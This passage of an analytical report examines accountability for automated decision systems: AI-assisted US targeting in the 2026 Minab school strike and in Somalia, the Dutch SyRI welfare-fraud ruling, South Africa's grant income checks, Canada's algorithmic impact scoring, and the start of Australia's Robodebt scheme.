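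Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that there is no sound basis for comparing human errors with those of autonomous weapon systems (AWS). Armies publish few statistics on human targeting errors, so nobody knows what error rate the machines have to beat. Human and machine errors are also hard to separate, since people label the data, set the threshold and then rely on the result. Bo argues that the existing accountability gap is not inevitable, since it stems partly from the law's focus on intended harm and governments' lack of will to pursue unintended harm.

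Bo expects criminal law to move towards punishing omissions, such as failing to supervise or stop a system, and to focus more on which risks the accused could foresee. So far, however, the ICC has required direct intent for attacks on civilians. Bo also warns against blaming the nearest operator, as happened to pilots after accidents with automated aircraft.

Heller's argument is strong for a single mistake. A soldier who misidentifies a vehicle doesn't know it at the time, but an army that measures a 10 per cent error rate and then removes the remaining checks knows beforehand that many of its targets will be the wrong people, though not which ones. If the reporting on Lavender is accurate, somebody made that decision deliberately. Accepting some errors isn't always criminal, as with artillery that sometimes misses, but an investigator could ask whether better checks were feasible and who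 rejected them.

Almost nobody has been held accountable for such decisions. Bo knew of no war-crimes prosecution anywhere over AI-enabled targeting. Kingsley reported that by December 2024 the IDF was known to have dismissed only two officers over the air campaign, both for a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers they had mistaken for militants. A military panel was examining hundreds of other strikes, and nobody had been charged. Eleven officers said the military rarely tried to count civilian deaths, even in its own reviews. Without those counts, it is hard to prove how many civilian deaths an officer should have expected from the next strike.

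## The 2026 strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran, while children were in class. More than 150 people died, most of them children. Unlike the mistakes that officers described in Gaza, which were mostly about people, this one was about a building. A US military database still listed the site as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, years after a wall had separated the school from the base. The US military prepared its strikes with the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by the software company Palantir.

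President Trump first blamed Iran, which is not known to have Tomahawks, as Anzalone (2026) notes in *UN Report*. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which carried out the strike, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" it with an American missile, according to Shalev (2026) in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. By late September the Pentagon had still not published the inquiry. It had also delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to a CNN report covered in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The fullest account of what went wrong therefore comes from more than two dozen anonymous current and former officials who spoke to Bloomberg for a September 2026 investigation, which NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises.

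### The death toll

Published counts range from 156 to 182:

- ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), from mid-March, gives 168 students and 14 teachers.
- Iran's government spoke in late March of more than 175 children and teachers, in a Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune (2026).
- Minab's prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, put the toll at 156. Shalev's breakdown of that figure (120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician) adds up to 155.
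- Independent investigators whom Shalev cites counted 157 dead, 123 of them children.

The two lower counts are probably more reliable, because they differ by only one death and one includes a breakdown. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran got its figure of more than 150 dead, including around 120 schoolchildren, from Iranian officials, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

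### How the school stayed on the target list

The school stood on land that had once been part of an IRGC naval compound. The signs that it had changed built up over several years:

- In 2016 a barrier and a separate entrance divided the school from the base, according to the New York Times report that ARY News summarises.
- By 2017 the walls appeared complete on commercial satellite images.
- In 2018 an image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.
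- In 2019 some US intelligence analysts noticed the changes and logged them, in a system with no connection to the main database that planners use for targeting.

Nobody updated the main database, which still listed the site as an IRGC facility. CENTCOM staff then created the coordinates for the strike from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main intelligence agency.

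NDTV cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite pictures that did not show the school. But pictures that old would date from early 2019, after the football pitch had appeared, so either they were older than reported or the people looking at them missed what was there. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) favours the second explanation and says officials failed to recognise subtle changes. The planners needed newer pictures in the first case, and more time or care in the second.

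The 2015 version of the US method for estimating civilian harm would have required analysts to warn the commander about pictures that old, and the commander might have asked for new ones. The current version is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether it keeps this rule or whether anyone followed it.

Planners could also have found the school without secret intelligence. Albergotti writes that an internet search could have prevented the disaster, and that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Planners have a legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, and a web search is clearly feasible for a strike planned in advance on a fixed building.

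The UN mission says the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, a detail missing from summaries of the Bloomberg investigation. If so, the planners had a second reason to attack besides the old label. That intelligence needed checking even more urgently than the label, because a commander can leave within an hour.

### A thousand targets in a day

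The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to military intelligence, initially with Google's help. According to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Google pulled out after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter against the work, and Palantir took over. Early Maven programs picked out objects in drone footage. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data on one screen, where staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. It can also suggest targets and help staff choose how to attack them. Hudson (2026) reports in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that the system supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

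The military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that the collapse of diplomatic talks shortly before the strikes had compressed work that would normally have taken much longer. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that Maven cut much of the preparation of target lists from hours to minutes.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, described the speed as an achievement. By Sankar's account, 50 to 100 people needed six months to plan about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, whereas in Iran one person did the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. At 40 hours a week, that leaves:

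(2 weeks × 40 hours × 60 minutes) ÷ 2,000 targets = 2.4 minutes per target

Sankar's claim is an unmeasured sales pitch, and it leaves out the other people who review targets. But nobody can check what a building is used for in 2.4 minutes, so even if he exaggerated severalfold, the checking had to happen somewhere else.

It should have happened in the reviews. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all handled the proposed target before the strike, according to The New Indian Express, and their confidence that it was military stayed high throughout. Five layers of review sound reassuring, but they help only if the reviewers look at different evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five reviewers has a 60 per cent chance of noticing that a building is a school. If they investigate separately, the chance that all five miss it is:

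0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01

If all five rely on the same database entry without checking it against other sources, they will all miss the error. The lawyer's advice would then be legally sound but based on the mistaken belief that the target was a naval base.

Albergotti's sources thought that the compound was probably on a list of targets that the US military has built up over decades. If so, Maven would have helped to turn an old entry into a strike quickly, along with a thousand others, rather than discovering the target itself. CENTCOM could have asked for computer vision software to compare recent images with old ones, but that normally happens only after a human reviewer notices something odd. Albergotti could not find out whether anyone asked for this comparison.

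### Duties on paper

The US military had rules meant to prevent exactly this. Schools belong on a no-strike list, and the 2015 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out who had to keep the list accurate:

- A named division of the DIA had to maintain a database of protected places, including educational ones.
- Intelligence agencies and the armed services' targeting centres had to identify such places and report them to the responsible analysis centre or command.
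- The commander of each region had to establish, maintain and approve the no-strike list for that region, and was supposed to appoint one person to coordinate it.
- The lists had to be kept in one authoritative national database, then called the Modernized Integrated Database.
- Each command had to set its own procedures for positively identifying targets.

The classified version has since replaced this text, so the duties in force in 2026 may have been different. If they were similar, most of them were not met at Minab. Analysts identified the change, but their report went to the wrong place, and the DIA's data stayed out of date. The school was presumably missing from CENTCOM's no-strike list, since Albergotti's experts say planners would have dropped the target if anyone had identified it as a school. CENTCOM's own procedures for identifying targets also did not catch the old label.

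Each organisation can nevertheless blame another. The analysts recorded the change, the DIA can say that nobody passed it on to its database, and CENTCOM can say that it used the official data. Officials on the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that they were examining why nobody had updated the record. The cause might be an official who ignored a message, or a gap between two computer systems that no official had the job of closing. In the second case, the rules assigned the task of maintaining the list but gave nobody the means to do it.

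The way the list works also makes the mistake more likely, because a school is protected only once somebody nominates it, while a military label stays until somebody removes it. One remedy is to give military labels an expiry date, as Zając suggests for limits on civilian harm. If nobody had checked a site for several years, planners could not strike it until someone checked it again. Rechecking thousands of targets just before a war would be a lot of work, but it could be done in peacetime.

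The estimate of civilian casualties would have been little help either. Once the building was labelled "IRGC", the 2015 worksheet would not have counted the children inside, so any proportionality judgement based on it was likely to be wrong.

### The missing civilian-harm reviewers

Another safeguard was the Pentagon's 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm. The Pentagon hired about 166 people to carry it out, and their work included mapping where civilians were before an attack (Crootof 2026, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*). The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025 (Allam 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). CENTCOM's team shrank from ten people to one. No member of a civilian-harm team looked at the Minab site before the strike.

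It's hard to know whether a full team would have caught the error. Ten people working three 12-hour days on 1,000 targets would have had about 22 minutes for each, against about two minutes for one person working alone. That is enough time for a web search and a look at a recent commercial image, and the team could have started with old records near towns. The reviewers might have trusted the database like everyone else, but their job was to ask who was in a building, so they had the best chance of questioning the label.

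### What Claude did inside Maven

Early suspicion fell on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, partly because Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out publicly days before the strike. Crootof reports that Anthropic had told the Pentagon Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk.

Journalists disagree about what the model did:

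- Albergotti says that language models such as Claude fed material into Maven by quickly scanning and summarising documents, and that they were far from being able to make targeting decisions.
- heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target.
- Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* describes an AI layer built on Claude that ranked and recommended targets.

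Part of the disagreement may come from treating Maven as one program. The Maven Smart System can suggest and rank targets, and it contains Claude, but that doesn't mean Claude did the ranking. Albergotti's account is better sourced because it draws on interviews, although the sources include people close to the bombing campaign and to Palantir who may have had reasons to play down the software's role. Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon has published a technical description that would settle the question.

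The extent of Claude's role may not matter much for this strike. Even Developments Today, which gives Claude the larger role, traces the failure to the DIA's outdated database, not to Maven's algorithms. A model summarising the target's file would have repeated the label, and the 2019 note was in another system. But if reviewers read the model's summaries instead of the original documents, the investigators should check whether those summaries left out the date of the information.

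### Who takes the blame

Albergotti blames the people who gather intelligence and maintain target lists, which fits the evidence well. Albergotti also argues that AI would probably have avoided the error because it can take in far more information than people can, but this is true only of software set up to look for such errors. Maven was handling the target and did not catch the error.

The officials on the Pentagon inquiry also describe a different human error, in which some CENTCOM staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The staff seem to have believed that the software performed this check, so they had less reason to do it themselves. If their training or the contract led them to believe this, much of the blame belongs to whoever wrote the training or the contract. If they merely assumed it, their superiors should have corrected them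 before the war.

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* quotes Palantir as saying it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The company also says there is no evidence its software was at fault. This division of labour is reasonable, since a contractor can't know what the DIA's analysts saw in 2019. It also fits Matthias's account of ordinary machines, but that account assumes that the user knows what the machine is specified to do. If CENTCOM staff thought Maven checked the data and Palantir thought CENTCOM did, the data went unchecked.

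After the strike, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies. They show that such a check could be built within months, which raises the question of why the Pentagon hadn't asked for it before relying on Maven in a war. Adding a safeguard after a disaster doesn't prove that the earlier product was defective, and companies would be slower to make improvements if it did. Crootof notes that military contractors are indemnified from product liability, so Palantir would probably pay nothing even if a court found a defect.

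The UN mission, which the Human Rights Council created in 2022 to investigate abuses in Iran, holds the United States responsible as a state. In September 2026 it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It reached the same finding about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd, which the United States denies carrying out. It also accused Iran's authorities of crimes against humanity in their crackdown on protesters.

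KBC's *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission concluded the school was the intended point of impact. Survivors said it was hit twice, which makes a stray missile unlikely. But US forces could have aimed at the building without knowing it was a school. The mission bases its case on recklessness, meaning that US forces directed the strikes while aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. It called the failures of verification "beyond mere negligence".

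This is hard to reconcile with the accounts from inside the Pentagon that reviewers were confident the site was military, because a person who is sure can't also be aware of a substantial risk. Both accounts can be true only if the awareness was more general. Senior officers knew that they were approving more than 1,000 targets in days, and some must have known that the civilian-harm team had almost disappeared. They may also have known that many records were old. Similarly, in the reported decision about Lavender, officers accepted a known error rate without knowing which targets were wrong. It is disputable whether such general knowledge amounts to recklessness about one school, and the International Criminal Court usually requires more than recklessness to convict an individual.

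The mission's report is not binding. The State Department gave it no credibility, and a White House spokeswoman replied that Iran was the only party to the conflict that had committed war crimes. Shalev says the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no answer.

Crootof focuses on the Pentagon's process for selecting targets rather than on the software or the question of crime. She compares the case with two earlier mistaken US strikes in Afghanistan, on a hospital in 2015 and on a family in 2021, both of which can be explained without AI. She accepts that nobody should go to prison if nobody acted wilfully, but this leaves the victims of accidents with no remedy in international or domestic law. She proposes a way to compensate them that doesn't depend on proving a crime. This would help the families in Minab more than a dispute about Maven. It would also give the Pentagon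 a financial reason to keep its records up to date, though it would not establish who ignored the 2019 note.

### Early Maven strikes in Somalia

One school can't show whether AI-assisted targeting kills more civilians than the older methods. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, a study for the monitoring group Airwars, looks for a pattern in Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven in December 2017. Airwars collects reports of strikes and of the civilians they harm. Shabibi compared its records for the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, to which the deaths per strike are added here by division:

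| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians:

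153 × (25 ÷ 64) ≈ 60

Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 come from the extra strikes and 19 from a higher death toll per strike. One of Maven's purposes was to find more targets faster, so it may have contributed to the first group. The second group is small enough that one or two unusually deadly strikes could account for it.

The study can't separate Maven's effect from that of other changes made at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military came to use private contractors more. Any of these changes could have raised the toll without AI. Airwars also doesn't know which strikes used Maven, because the Pentagon rarely says. The study is therefore weak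 evidence that AI made strikes deadlier, though it is a fair answer to those who claim that AI has made them safer, because it finds no evidence of that in Somalia.

Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in October 2019. During the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat, who says two friends were driving him home from work at an olive press, lost an arm, and both friends died. The military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show who was in it.

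The public learned of Maven's part in that attack only in 2026, from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. According to Airwars, officials first said in February 2024, after strikes on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria, that Maven had helped identify particular targets. Before then, an injured civilian would have had little reason to ask about the software. If the Pentagon published which strikes used Maven, with its own estimates of deaths, researchers could compare strikes with and without it under the same rules of engagement. Within weeks of the Minab strike, before the inquiry had finished, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its long-term funding. Hudson objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm.

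## A Dutch court and a Canadian questionnaire weigh civil systems

Software that decides about benefits usually faces more outside checks than software that helps choose military targets. In the Netherlands, judges applied the civil proportionality test to SyRI, a system for finding welfare fraud, six years after the law behind it took effect. In Canada, officials have to score a system on a questionnaire before they launch it, and the score determines which safeguards it needs. The questionnaire comes early enough to change a system's design, unlike slow court review, but it is less independent because the people who want the system do the scoring.

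### What SyRI linked

SyRI is short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, roughly "risk indication system". Cities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and labour inspectors could ask the minister of social affairs to run it, usually on one neighbourhood, to look for people who might be cheating on benefits or taxes or breaking labour law. Officials had tried the idea in 2005, before the SyRI law existed, when they used water companies' consumption figures to check the living arrangements of benefit recipients in 65 municipalities.

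The law listed 17 categories of data that officials could combine, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and permits. In its judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague District Court found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data that is not eligible". A project worked like this:

1. The agencies sent their files to a central foundation, which replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
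2. The foundation linked the files and ran them through a risk model. Each risk indicator was worth a number of points, and a total below a fixed cut-off did not produce a hit.
3. The foundation decoded the hits and passed them to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who decided which ones deserved investigation.
4. The minister sent the agencies a "risk report" on each of those people. It could stay on a register for two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it.

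A risk report did not stop anyone's benefit. But the law did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or that a report about them existed. They could find out by asking to see the register, though few would think to ask. The government only had to announce the start of each project in its official gazette.

The government gave a few examples of possible indicators, such as a couple who claim benefits at separate addresses but live together, or a person who has several lock-up garages and registers several vehicles within a short time. It also told the judges that an indicator's points depended partly on how improbable it was, with rarer indicators scoring more.

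Rarity is a poor measure of suspicion, however. Suppose that 1 per cent of both honest and dishonest claimants own a boat, while 20 per cent of honest claimants and 60 per cent of dishonest ones collect their post at another address. Owning a boat is no evidence of fraud, but collecting post elsewhere triples the odds of it. Points based on rarity alone would still count the boat more heavily. The inspectorate may have corrected for this, since rarity was only one factor and the government said that inspectors had validated the indicators, but no outsider could check.

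### Why secrecy decided the case

A coalition of civil-liberties groups sued the state, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. SyRI passed most of the proportionality test quite easily:

- Legitimate aim. Neither side disputed that fighting fraud protects a welfare system that depends on public trust.
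- Suitability. The claimants argued that SyRI's projects had caught little. The judges answered that the state didn't have to prove the system's effectiveness in advance, and that SyRI was not an unsuitable tool.
- Necessity. The state put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and the claimants did not contest the figures. They proposed stricter checks on new applications as an alternative, but gave too few facts to show that these would be enough.

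The judges were lenient about suitability. The state had run five projects under the new law and had used SyRI or its precursors in 22 others between 2008 and 2014, so officials could have counted the frauds each one uncovered.

The court found that SyRI did not strike a fair balance. The government kept the risk model, the indicators and the data used in each project secret, even from the judges, so they could not verify how it had built what it called a "simple decision tree". They also found it hard to see how anyone named in a risk report could defend themselves against it. Nor could they assess the risk of bias. The state admitted that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and a model using that much data might treat poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. Analysts reviewed the hits, but this did not reassure the judges because the analysts' method was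 also secret.

Secrecy was decisive because the judges had to be satisfied that the safeguards were adequate. They didn't presume that SyRI was bad, but they wouldn't trust an assurance that nobody could test. They knew the system's purpose but couldn't tell how far it intruded on people's lives in a given project or whether it intruded more than necessary, so they couldn't conclude that it would always be proportionate.

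Governments can reasonably want to keep a fraud model secret, because people who know the indicators can avoid them. The judges left room for this, objecting to the lack of insight into the model "or at least" the lack of other legal safeguards to make up for it. An independent body that examined the model in confidence might have been such a safeguard, but SyRI had nothing like it. Each agency judged only whether its own files were necessary, and nobody independent reviewed the combination beforehand. A national steering group advised the minister, but its advice wasn't binding and its members came from agencies with an interest in catching fraud. The state also hadn't carried out a separate privacy assessment for each of the five projects.

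The court ruled on the legislation and did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone or accused the wrong people. As a result, the claimants didn't have to prove harm by a system they couldn't see, and the public still doesn't know how accurate SyRI was. The judges refused to order the government to destroy the data. They also refused to order it to release the risk models, because a separate administrative procedure existed for that.

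The law made the minister responsible for the data processing, so it was fairly clear who had to answer for it. The state lost the legal basis for SyRI and had to pay €3,250.51 in costs, but the ruling didn't require any official to explain how the model worked. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal, and Rotterdam and several other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit.

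### South Africa's income checks

In a South African case, the rule was known, which made it easier to challenge. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults with almost no income. The government introduced it in May 2020, during the pandemic. From April 2022 people could apply only online, and the social security agency checked their means against government databases and bank accounts. If the two checks disagreed, the bank check took priority.

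In the High Court judgment *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Twala (2025) noted that approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. The checks probably explain only part of that fall, because the new rules also cut the income limit from R595 to R350. The government later raised the limit to R624.

The bank check counted every deposit as income. If a woman's brother sent her R700 to pass on to their mother, she would be over the limit and lose the grant for that month. Australia's Robodebt scheme also used a crude method to estimate people's earnings. Both sides in the South African case accepted that the databases were unreliable. Someone who had left a student aid scheme or an unemployment fund could still be listed as a member, and couldn't correct the error on appeal because the rules barred new evidence.

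In January 2025 Twala struck down both checks and the ban on new evidence. He applied South Africa's constitutional standard of reasonableness, not the four-step test, though the checks would have failed that test at an earlier step than SyRI did. He accepted that a grant needs safeguards against fraud, but concluded that the government was using these checks to keep the number of recipients down and save money, which isn't a legitimate aim for an anti-fraud check.

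That conclusion about motive is open to dispute, because a crude check can exclude people through carelessness alone. Twala did have some evidence for it. The government had argued that a narrower definition of income would cost up to R60 billion more a year, and it had budgeted for 10.5 million recipients although it estimated that 18.3 million people had insufficient means. The ruling also doesn't depend entirely on motive, because a single deposit is poor evidence of regular income whatever the government intended.

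The government's appeal suspended the ruling, as Daily Maverick (2026) reported, so the checks have continued. At the Supreme Court of Appeal on 25 August 2026, counsel for the agency said that about 15 million people were on the system and that human checks would cause "administrative paralysis", according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. He accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal. The court reserved judgment, and in late November the government was still waiting for it, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. If the ruling stands, between 3 million and 13 million more people could qualify, according to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Extended for Another Year, Minister Announces*. The Institute for Economic Justice, one of the two organisations that brought the case,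 says the Treasury is pressing the agency to use similar checks for child, disability and old-age grants.

Jason Brickhill, who represented the two organisations, told the appeal judges that a government that wants fewer recipients should openly change who is eligible. A minister who lowers an income limit has to defend the new number, but a bank check that misreads deposits can have the same effect on the budget without anyone announcing a decision. Accountability was also weak in court, where Twala criticised the social development department and the agency for leaving most of the defence to the National Treasury.

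### How Canada scores a system

Both of these rulings came years after the systems had started. Canada's federal government tries to settle the question before launch. It introduced the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in March 2019, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020. The directive applies to any tool that makes an administrative decision about a client, or an assessment related to such a decision, so it also covers software that only advises. The Secretariat is the staff of the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees how the government is run.

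The directive makes one person responsible for meeting its requirements, either the assistant deputy minister (a senior civil servant) in charge of the programme or someone else whom the head of the department names. In its *Text changes to the Directive* (2024), the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed requiring the substitute to be a "senior official". The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger senior-level accountability, better testing and more transparency among the amendments of June 2025.

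The responsible official must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before launch. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its May 2026 version, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. Officials complete it at the start of design and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system they built.

Suppose a federal department wants a program that compares tax and bank records and suspends a person's housing benefit when it suspects an overpayment. The last column of the table gives invented scores for this system:

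| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Invented system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project: reasons for automating, vulnerable clients | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System: what it does, who built it | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm: whether it learns and can explain its results | 9 | 15 | 7 |
| Decision: the type of decision | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Impact: rights, health, income, how long the effects last | 20 | 52 | 32 |
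| Data: personal information, sources, bias | 16 | 55 | 26 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 92 |

The department then works out the level in three steps:

1. It calculates the raw score as a percentage: 92 ÷ 169 ≈ 54 per cent.
2. It adds up its mitigation points, which it earns for things like consulting people, checking data quality, keeping audit trails and protecting privacy. The maximum is 77. If it has at least 80 per cent of them, which means 62 points, it may deduct 15 per cent from the raw score. This department has 61, so it deducts nothing.
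3. It looks up the level. Up to 25 per cent is Level I, 26 to 50 is Level II, 51 to 75 is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV. The system is at Level III.

The level determines the safeguards. In the 2023 version of the directive, the main ones were:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Final decision | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A person | A person |
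| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Approval to operate | No extra approval | No extra approval | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The department must also explain more at higher levels. At Level I it only has to publish a general explanation of common results, but at Levels III and IV it must explain each refusal of a benefit to the person affected and tell them how to challenge it. The invented system would therefore need a person to decide each suspension, one outside expert, individual explanations, and approval from the head of the department.

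### What the points can hide

If the department earned one more mitigation point, it would have 62 and could take the deduction:

92 × 0.85 = 78.2, and 78.2 ÷ 169 ≈ 46 per cent

The system would drop to Level II. The program could then suspend someone's housing benefit without a person looking at the case, and the head of the department wouldn't have to approve it. It makes sense to reward a department for good data and proper records, but those measures don't replace a human decision. Losing its rent money would affect a family about the same whether the system scored 61 points or 62.

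Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so not knowing can make a system look safer. If the invented department couldn't answer the questions about its data that had added 10 points, its score would fall to 82, or 49 per cent, and the system would again be at Level II. American analysts estimating civilian casualties instead err towards a higher estimate in several places, for example by rounding up.

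The scoring can also understate a single grave harm. The impact area is worth 52 of the 169 points, so a system with the worst possible answer to every question about rights, health, income and reversibility would score 31 per cent from that area, only enough for Level II. It would need another 35 points from the other five areas to reach Level III. Most dangerous systems would probably get them because they tend to use a lot of personal data, but a simple program that used little data might not, even if its effect were devastating. The average impact question is worth 2.6 points, about 1.5 per cent of the total, so the risk that people lose their homes could count for less than a few routine answers about data sources.

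In the Canadian questionnaire, the algorithm area, which includes whether a system can explain its results, is worth 15 points, or 9 per cent of the total, so the kind of secrecy that made SyRI unlawful could add only modestly to its score. In the civil proportionality test, by contrast, a good result on one step can't make up for failure on another. The Treasury Board could get closer to this test by letting certain answers set a minimum level. For example, if a wrong decision could make someone lose their home, the system might start at Level III whatever its total.

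The score also leaves out what the system is meant to achieve. Officials must give their reasons for automating, but no points measure whether the benefits justify the harm. Like the casualty cut-off values in US targeting, the level determines who must approve the system and how closely it is reviewed, not whether the decision is right. A useless system with a low score would pass, although a court could reject it as unsuitable. The directive does require departments to consult their lawyers from the beginning, so the question of whether the benefits justify the harm may come up then.

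### Who checks the answers

Departments score their own systems. They have to consult their lawyers and are supposed to involve privacy officials, and the Secretariat oversees compliance, but the people answering the questions usually want the system to go ahead. From Level II upwards, an outside expert must also review the system. According to Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the reviewer may come from a university, a civil society group, another government body or a commercial vendor. The directive requires the department to consult the reviewer and publish the findings or a summary, but not to follow the advice. The Hague judges criticised a similar weakness in SyRI's steering group. Canada's arrangement is better because the public can read what the reviewer found and see whether the department ignored it.

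The evidence on how well departments comply is mostly indirect. The government's third review of the directive, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, listed peer review, explanations, periodic review and the timing of publication among the challenges and risks. The 2023 version requires departments to publish both the assessment and the peer review before launch, which suggests that some had been late. In 2025 the Secretariat added more detailed questions and more space to describe a system's effects, so the earlier answers were probably too thin to be useful. These changes show where officials found the rules weak, but measuring compliance would require comparing the published assessments with a full list of the systems in use, and then auditing some of the answers.

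A published assessment gives the system's impact level and the reasons for it, but readers can't tell from it whether the department answered truthfully. To check a claim that the data are accurate, for example, they would need access to the data. The directive also excludes systems that departments developed or bought before April 2020.

The government also handles violations internally. The Treasury Board can take any measure it considers appropriate under Canada's law on public finances, and its compliance rules set out consequences for institutions and individuals. A person wrongly cut off can use whatever appeal already existed, because the directive only requires departments to tell people about it.

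The assessment may be most useful to someone who does go to court. The state kept its model secret from the judges in The Hague and told them that inspectors had validated it. A Canadian judge could compare the department's published answers with what the system did, and would know which official was responsible for those answers.

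## Robodebt and the search for who was responsible

Canada's directive makes one official responsible for an automated system before it starts, but Australia had nobody in that position for the scheme known as Robodebt, which used software to claim back welfare benefits. From 2015 to 2019 the government accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing it money, using a calculation that its own lawyers had questioned before the scheme began. Working out who was responsible took a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), then a disciplinary process for 16 officials and an anti-corruption investigation that ended in March 2026.

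### A division sum instead of a judgement

Benefits for Australians with little or no work depend on their earnings each fortnight, so that help arrives when earnings stop. Employers, however, report wages to the tax office by the year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared the two sets of records for years and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Its staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, asking the employer for exact pay details.

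Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reproduces the inquiry's account of what replaced this:

1. Software compared the employer's figure with what the recipient had declared.
2. If they differed, the department told the recipient to explain the difference online.
3. If the recipient didn't reply, couldn't disprove the employer's figure or simply agreed with it, the software spread the income evenly over the period that the employer had given, often a whole year.
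4. Wherever the average was high enough to reduce the benefit, the software recorded an overpayment. The department then demanded the money, often with a 10 per cent penalty.

Suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and earns nothing for the next 13. The average is A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight. To keep the sums simple, assume an invented benefit of A$600 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. The person reports all earnings correctly.

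| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit due, and paid | A$0 | A$600 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due according to the average | A$200 | A$200 |
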